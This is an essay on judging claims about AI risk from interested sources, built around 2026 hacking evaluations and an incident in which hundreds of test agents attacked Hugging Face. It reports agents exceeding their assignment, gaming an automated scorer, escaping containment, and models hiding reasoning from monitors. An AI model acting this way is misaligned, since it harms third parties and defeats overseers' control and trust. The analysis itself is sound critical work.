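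In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote that "we were played". He noted that Anthropic had switched off some protections for its test, which made the task easier than a real attack. He also argued that models anyone can download could do much of the same work under simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He disputed how urgent the threat was but accepted that it existed, and he thought Anthropic's demonstration proved that governments and companies needed to prepare.

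The evidence for the claim about downloadable models was weaker than it seemed. AISLE, a security company, had published a test supporting it, but the company had picked out the relevant code for the models to examine, and finding a flaw in a whole program is much harder. AISLE also benefits commercially if customers believe that the software around a model matters more than the model, so it was no more neutral than Anthropic.

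In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport compared scores on a well-known security benchmark. Mythos got 83.1 percent and Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 got 66.6 percent. He called this solid incremental progress, though the same scores also mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 percent. In another of Anthropic's tests, the share of flaws in the Firefox browser that the model could turn into working attacks rose from 1 to 72 percent, but Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defenses. All these numbers came from the company, and Newport noted that it was hard to judge a model that Anthropic had kept private.

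The British government's AI Security Institute did have access to Mythos, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

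The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

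Journalists wrote opposite headlines about these results. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* emphasized the completed attack. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, emphasized the doubt about well-defended systems and said the question was still open. Both articles were based on accurate findings, but anyone who read only one would have missed half of the institute's conclusion.

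A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the corporate simulation could be partly luck. Completing Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before.

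### Was Mythos on trend?

METR estimated that Mythos could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 16 hours, with a 50 percent success rate, and many people online reacted with alarm. In May, Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, that the estimate covers only software, and that much of the recent improvement probably came from tools such as code interpreters. He also said that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

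He was right that the chart couldn't show general intelligence or reliability. The evidence about the trend was weaker. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, notes that Epoch had not released an official score for Mythos. Outsiders had estimated one, and Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, probably from more tests.

Mythos could also have been ordinary overall but unusually good at hacking. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and then found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend. Nobody knew yet whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

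A trend shows how surprising a model is, not how dangerous it is. A model that improves exactly as expected can still be the first able to take over a small company's network without help.

Marcus's point about the 50 percent bar is also weaker for attackers than for customers. An accountant can't use an agent that fails half the time, but a criminal can, because he can try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, as in the institute's first test, and the attempts are independent, three attempts give a 66 percent chance of at least one success and ten give 97 percent. Real attackers would succeed less often, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

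Marcus also predicted that Mythos would score under 20 percent, and perhaps under 10, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid online work AI can do. This is a testable forecast and useful to people worried about jobs, but it has little bearing on hacking, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting the model.

### A victim reports an attack

Hugging Face gave the first public account of the July 2026 attack on its systems in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It described an autonomous AI agent system that had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and stolen credentials. Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and told law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the disclosure on 20 July, before OpenAI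 had given its own account.

OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. In its technical report the following month, OpenAI said it had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could really do, and that it had not intended the attack.

Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion is hard to read as publicity. The company told customers that its systems had contained serious flaws, advised them to replace their access tokens and apologized. A company that wanted attention would hardly choose to announce that it had failed to keep an intruder out. Hugging Face also couldn't have been promoting OpenAI's models, because it didn't know they were involved, and it had given its account to the police, who could investigate it.

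Hugging Face had its own interests in how it described the attack. A victim looks less careless if its attacker was unprecedented. The company also reported that safeguards on commercial models had blocked its attempts to analyze the attack, so it had used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's business is hosting such models, so it benefits from its own conclusion that defenders should have one ready. These interests affect how the company explained the attack, but they don't make it likely that it invented or exaggerated the attack. OpenAI's admission settles any remaining doubt about whether the attack happened, since OpenAI was accepting blame that could be used against it in court.

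### The outside investigation

On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and three outside researchers published their own. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

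*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously assumed that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

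Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the answers to their test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Some agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

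The investigation was independent, but OpenAI defined its scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training, and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators were free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it hadn't, except where noted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their data was missing some of the agents' activity, and there was still so much of it that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they described as often unreliable.

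The investigators also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced their drafting. That would have pushed them to be gentle with OpenAI. But METR and Redwood exist to study dangers from AI, so a dramatic incident makes their work look more important. Neither motive would have had much effect on their count of the agents on the board, because they had the messages, but their account of why the agents did it depends more on judgment.

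The Decoder reports that METR now wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

### What has emerged since October

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accepts that the attack happened but rejects the popular story about it. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he complained of "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI had called the attack a warning shot for the world and stressed that no human had directed it.

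California's attorney general and OpenAI each have a reason to prefer their own explanation of the attack. If it mainly showed what AI can now do, every developer shares the problem, and OpenAI's spokesman said something close to this to reporters in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California has a case if the main cause was negligence. Both explanations can be true, because agents can do something nobody asked for in a test that a more careful company would have contained.

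Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these are cases of OpenAI losing control of agents during testing, as the company itself told investigators, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California says OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of them, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

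If the figures are right, OpenAI kept more than 50 further incidents to itself, which weakens the theory that AI companies spread stories about runaway agents to advertise their products. Many of the incidents may have been too minor to publish, and lawyers may have advised silence, but a company that considered them good publicity would have had little reason to withhold them.

California also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent in a training run allegedly escaped and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but according to the state, the run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

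Officials can get the facts wrong too. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states want answers from OpenAI and says the company "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI and the outside investigators say the company was using the model only internally. A reader could easily conclude from the announcement that OpenAI had put a dangerous product on sale.

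### Capability, unauthorized action and extinction

The July attack and the British tests show that in 2026 some AI models can carry out long attacks on computer networks without a person directing each step. Evidence for this comes from a government laboratory, a victim and the company responsible. Agents also sometimes carry out such attacks when nobody has asked them to. The evidence for this is mainly the July attack, though METR's list of other incidents suggests that it wasn't a freak event.

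These findings don't show how often such things will happen to ordinary users. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and says that those in its public products would have flagged the attack. Outsiders would need access to those safeguards to test this claim. Researchers interviewed for Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expected that better security controls would not be enough as agents become more capable.

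The findings also leave the chance of extinction unsettled. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told CBS News in August that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". But in November he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Anthropic's Hubinger puts it above 10 percent within a decade. Delangue has an interest in people feeling safe with freely available models, but he and Hubinger could also disagree this much while accepting every fact about the attack.

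Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction. She believes an incident like July's was certain to happen if AI is that dangerous and 80 percent likely if it isn't, because companies run careless tests either way. After the incident, she should raise her estimate to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80), or about 12 percent. If she had thought the incident only 20 percent likely in the safer case, she should raise it to about 36 percent. She cannot determine from the transcripts whether 80 or 20 percent is correct.

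The attack also lacked much of what causing human extinction would require. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face drove them out within days. Someone who expects future systems to be uncontrollable can answer that these agents were far less capable than those systems would be, and that OpenAI learned of the attack too late to prevent it.

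## How to weigh a claim from an interested source

Delangue and Hubinger can't both be right about the chance of extinction, and each gains something if people believe him. A listener who can't check such claims can easily go wrong by believing a speaker because he is an expert or disbelieving him because he profits.

Expertise is narrower than people assume. Jacob Coxon warned on television that humanity might not survive the next five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended him against false stories about his career but distinguished what Coxon was in a position to know from what he wasn't. Coxon's three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic make him a good witness to what people there think, but not an authority on whether humanity will survive.

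Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar point about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent or greater risk of catastrophe. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton's figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, but so is Huang's own estimate that there is zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. That is a reason to doubt his 10 percent too, but zero is harder to defend because it leaves no room for error.

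The opposite mistake was common in the autumn of 2026. In *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Messer (2026) wrote that the end of humanity is not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Huang said of AI leaders who warn of doomsday, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons", which Hong (2026) used as a headline. At a conference in New Delhi in October, Andrew Ng said the motives for such warnings were publicity, investment and rules that block free competing models, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

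Concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is an unreliable source for chemistry, but other chemists tested the structure and it held up. Sam Altman made a similar argument in an interview with *Vanity Fair*, in response to the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing. According to 赵's *Altman深度访谈*, he admitted that some people use the fear of extinction as an excuse for concentrating power, but said that this doesn't mean the risk is absent. His logic is sound, although he is an interested source himself.

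Motive still matters when a listener has to take somebody's word. If a company only announces that its model is dangerous, the listener is relying on its honesty and judgment, so a motive to say this whether or not it is true is a reason to give the announcement less weight. The company's motive makes no difference if it publishes a proof or a complete record of an attack, because other people can check the evidence themselves.

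### How far should a statement move a listener?

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Under this rule, the weight of a claim depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous. The system's maker benefits from issuing warnings, and it warns about 80 percent of dangerous systems and 60 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe, so the maker warns about roughly 160 dangerous systems and 480 safe ones. Since 160 of those 640 warnings are correct, a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20 to 25 percent.

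The table gives the same calculation for other speakers. All the rates are invented.

| Speaker | What the speaker does | How often, if the system is dangerous | How often, if it is safe | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that gains by warning | Warns | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Independent tester | Warns | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Firm that gains by reassuring | Calls it safe | 60% | 90% | 14% |
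| Firm that gains by warning | Doesn't warn | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| Firm that gains by reassuring | Doesn't call it safe | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The firm that gains by warning catches as many dangerous systems as the independent tester does. Its warnings are worth less only because it also warns about so many safe systems. It is therefore useful to ask whether an executive would have said the same thing about a safe system, which is easier to answer than whether he is lying.

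The last two rows show why statements against interest are valuable. When a firm that profits from reassurance won't call its system safe, the listener's estimate should rise to 50 percent, twice what it should be after a warning from a firm that profits from warnings.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether warnings are independent. Five independent warnings from firms like the one in the first row would raise the estimate to about 51 percent. If four of the firms were only repeating the fifth, the estimate should stay at 25 percent.

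Nobody knows the real rates. A company's past warnings offer some guidance, but they are few, and people still argue about whether the one about GPT-2 was a mistake. A listener can also choose rates that justify what she already believes. The method is best used to estimate the direction and rough size of a change in belief. It doesn't work for anyone who starts from a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise it.

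### Seven steps for checking a claim

1. Restate the claim exactly. In November 2026 Hinton told the *Guardian* that an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, such as a worldwide blackout, could come that year or the next. The headline of 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) means that he expects one within 14 months. "Could" had become "expects".
2. Mark it as a capability claim or a danger claim, and split it if it is both.
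3. Find the test behind it, with the date, the model and the setup. For a claim that AI makes mistakes, Morris would also ask what it is being compared with, since a diagnostic tool that errs less often than doctors do may help patients.
4. Ask who gains if people believe the claim, and in which direction the gain pushes. People who repeat it can have interests too.
5. Look for statements against interest and for costly acts. On 25 November Dario Amodei granted that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors. He didn't say where they should lie, so the remark cost Anthropic nothing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* sets it beside the company's share registration document, which tells investors that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next.
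6. Look for independent replication, meaning separate evidence and not just another outlet carrying the same story.
7. Ask what would change the speaker's mind. If nothing would, the statement reveals something about the speaker and very little about AI.

Many claims will fail the third step because no test for them exists. With those claims, the remaining steps still help a listener judge how much to trust someone's word.

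### An alarming claim: models too unsafe to release

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates".

That is a claim about what employees believe, and it became stronger as it spread. The article's headline includes the phrase "models too powerful to ever release", and one commentator took it to mean that a "cognitive nuclear bomb" was near. Mills doesn't say how many employees she means by "many". The researcher she quotes at most length predicts that models will be able to trick people if companies keep making them smarter. Mills herself writes that the internal models have not yet surpassed human intellect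 in virtually every field.

The article makes both capability claims and a danger claim. The capability claims are that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and that they have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The danger claim is that releasing them would be unsafe, which also depends on the safeguards around the finished product.

Mills names no model or test when she describes the problems with controlling AI. Her sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, but she doesn't say how often. That description would fit a model that does this once in ten thousand runs or one that does it every other time. Her evidence of capability is better because it can be checked independently. She reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude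 to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting Anthropic, though a correct proof wouldn't show whether anyone can control the model.

The people and companies involved have conflicting interests. A company may want people to hear that it has built something astonishing, but it can't earn much from a product it never sells. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time that morning. Nothing shows that the article caused the fall, and investors also had news from Nvidia the day before to consider, which a congressman mentioned in response to the story. The unnamed employees get no fame from speaking, and those who own shares could lose money. But some of them want their companies to stop training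 new models, and a frightening article helps that cause. Anonymity protects them from their employers but also keeps readers from learning which of them have that aim.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied the story. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The delay was a sacrifice, although outsiders don't know how long it lasted. Anthropic has given up less in its political proposals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, the company has proposed a safety bill that would take effect only at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

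Tom's Hardware and IBTimes UK both covered the claim, but they relied on Axios, so the three articles amount to one report. The closest thing to replication is an October assessment of Anthropic's research by METR. According to the summary in Shapira's *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, METR found that progress was about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for roughly 80 percent of the gain. This supports the claim of rapid advances, but it is not evidence that the models are uncontrollable. An outside evaluator would need access to the models to show that.

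Mills's sources disagree about whether the problem can be fixed, and none of them describes a result that would settle it. Whether the companies release the models won't settle it either, because a release could mean that the safeguards now work or that executives chose profits over safety, as some of the employees fear.

Hubinger and Coxon had already shown in September that some of the staff were frightened, so a good reporter could probably have found two dozen worried people even if the models were fit for release. Suppose the chance of such an article was 90 percent if the models were unfit and 50 percent if they were fit. A reader who had put the chance that they were unfit at 20 percent should then raise it to 31 percent. That is high enough to take seriously, and it is a good reason to demand the test results.

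### A dismissive claim: AI is "completely in our control"

On a tour of Europe in October, Huang told Fortune in London that AI was "completely in our control" and that better containment and monitoring of agents could have prevented the security incidents so far (Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*). In Berlin on 22 October, he called talk of the end of civilization an invention that thrives because it makes headlines (Newsbeast's *Δεν είναι αλήθεια ότι η AI θα είναι το τέλος*, 2026).

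Huang's claim about control is false if taken literally, because OpenAI did not control the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. But he discussed such incidents in the same interview, so he presumably meant that people can control AI if they contain it properly, which is a more reasonable claim and the one worth checking.

Huang's claim about danger rests on a claim about what containment tools can do, and he cited no test of those tools. Researchers could test them by repeating July's evaluation in a better-secured environment and counting how many agents got out, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest evidence is the escape that California alleges happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. Huang could cite how quickly OpenAI noticed the escape, while a critic could cite how long the training run continued.

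Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, and it opposes strict regulation. It also sells a new tool for confining agents that stray. Huang's position, that the incidents are real but better containment would prevent them, suits both products, though it could still be correct. Claiming that AI poses no danger would not help sell the tool, and claiming that nobody can control AI would threaten chip sales.

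Some of what he says seems to go against his interest. He told Bloomberg that he would stop supplying a developer of unsafe AI, though he called the question hypothetical and said there was a limit to how far Nvidia would judge its customers (Mint's *Will NVIDIA supply chips to develop unsafe AI?*). Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. Nvidia loses no money on these promises until it turns down an order. The company is also giving $250 million over five years to British research on AI safety. The sum is substantial, but it is about a fortieth of the nearly $10 billion that Nvidia has pledged to invest in Europe, and it pays for access to advanced computers, which is Nvidia's line of business. Part of the research is on ways to control AI agents, and if scientists still need five years to study that, the word "completely" is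 too strong.

Ng agrees with Huang that the July attack exposed engineering problems, though he adds that important work remains. He compares AI to aircraft, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. The argument is good when people notice the faults and survive them. It is less reassuring about models that conceal their reasoning from their monitors, if Mills's sources are right that some do, and not reassuring at all about an accident that leaves nobody to fix anything. Huang makes the same comparison, but airlines are very strictly regulated, as Altman pointed out when he used it.

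Huang would consider new regulation once there was a clear gap in existing law, according to Whiteside, in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*. He has named no evidence that would change his mind on extinction, and no evidence could move a forecaster who really meant zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts the zero with his advice some weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since a lab can lose control of its agents without ending the world, but the August advice is hard to reconcile with "completely in our control".

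The head of Nvidia would very probably call AI controllable whether it is dangerous or safe. If the chance of his saying so is 95 percent when AI is dangerous and 99 percent when it is safe, a listener who thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 19 percent. His argument about containment deserves more attention than his assurance, because other people can test the argument.

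### Baum's proposals for answering politicized skepticism

The procedure helps one listener judge one claim. Baum, whose 2018 paper described doubt as a political tool, also asked what a whole field could do about it. He wanted honest skeptics to know that others might exploit their doubts, and to turn down speaking invitations where that seemed likely. He suggested that researchers work harder to reach a consensus on superintelligence and then publicize it, because people accept a scientific finding more readily when they know scientists agree. He hoped someone would persuade AI companies, while their habits were still forming, not to politicize the subject. He also warned against letting companies demand proof of catastrophe before governments act, since proof might come too late.

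Eight years later, the consensus he hoped for doesn't exist, and the industry has a super PAC. His advice to skeptics has held up better, though it has a drawback. If Narayanan and Kapoor refused every platform whose owner liked their conclusions, the public would hear less from two of the more careful people in the debate.

For false claims that are already circulating, Baum recommended a handbook on debunking. It advises writers to lead with the correct information, warn readers before repeating a falsehood, and replace the false explanation with a true one. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert showed in 1994 why the replacement matters. Their participants read about a warehouse fire and were told that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did so when the story gave another cause for the fire.

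Because corrections work imperfectly, it is better to prevent false beliefs. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) gives priority to stopping falsehoods before they spread, as Baum explains in *October Newsletter*. Later research was somewhat more encouraging about correction. Some psychologists had feared that corrections backfire and strengthen the false belief, but Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found no backfire when they tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 Americans.

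These methods work only when the right answer is known. The closet was known to be empty, and an editor can likewise correct a report that 95 percent of AI pilots fail, or that OpenAI had released the model behind the July attack. Nobody can correct Hubinger's 10 percent or Huang's zero in this way, because nobody knows the right figure. A campaigner who calls either figure misinformation is claiming to know how the dispute will end. Baum also has a stake, since he directs an institute that studies global catastrophes, and the institute has more work if people worry about them.

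### What if no source is disinterested?

The same could be said of nearly everyone in this dispute. Axios wants scoops, and even government testers want budgets. A cynic might conclude that the independent tester in the table doesn't exist and that listeners should ignore everyone.

By Bayes' rule, a claim is evidence, even from an interested source, if the source is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. A tester with a strong interest in alarming people can still be informative if it publishes its tasks and lets others rerun them, because it will then have trouble calling a safe system dangerous without being caught.

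It also helps to compare sources with opposite interests. If a firm that gains from warnings issues one, and a firm that gains from reassurance declines to call the system safe, the listener's estimate should rise from 20 to 57 percent, provided the two firms judged independently. Something similar happened with the July attack. OpenAI admitted to it at the risk of lawsuits, and Ng and Huang, who think the fear of extinction is nonsense, accept that it happened and that agents need better containment.

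A listener who ignores every interested source still isn't neutral, because she keeps the opinion she started with, which she probably got from such sources. She may also have a stake of her own, such as a threatened job or a pension fund invested heavily in Nvidia. One protection against bias is to imagine the same source making the opposite claim and check whether she would give it the same weight. Anyone impressed by two dozen unnamed employees who think the models are too dangerous to release should be about as impressed by two dozen who think they are safe to release.
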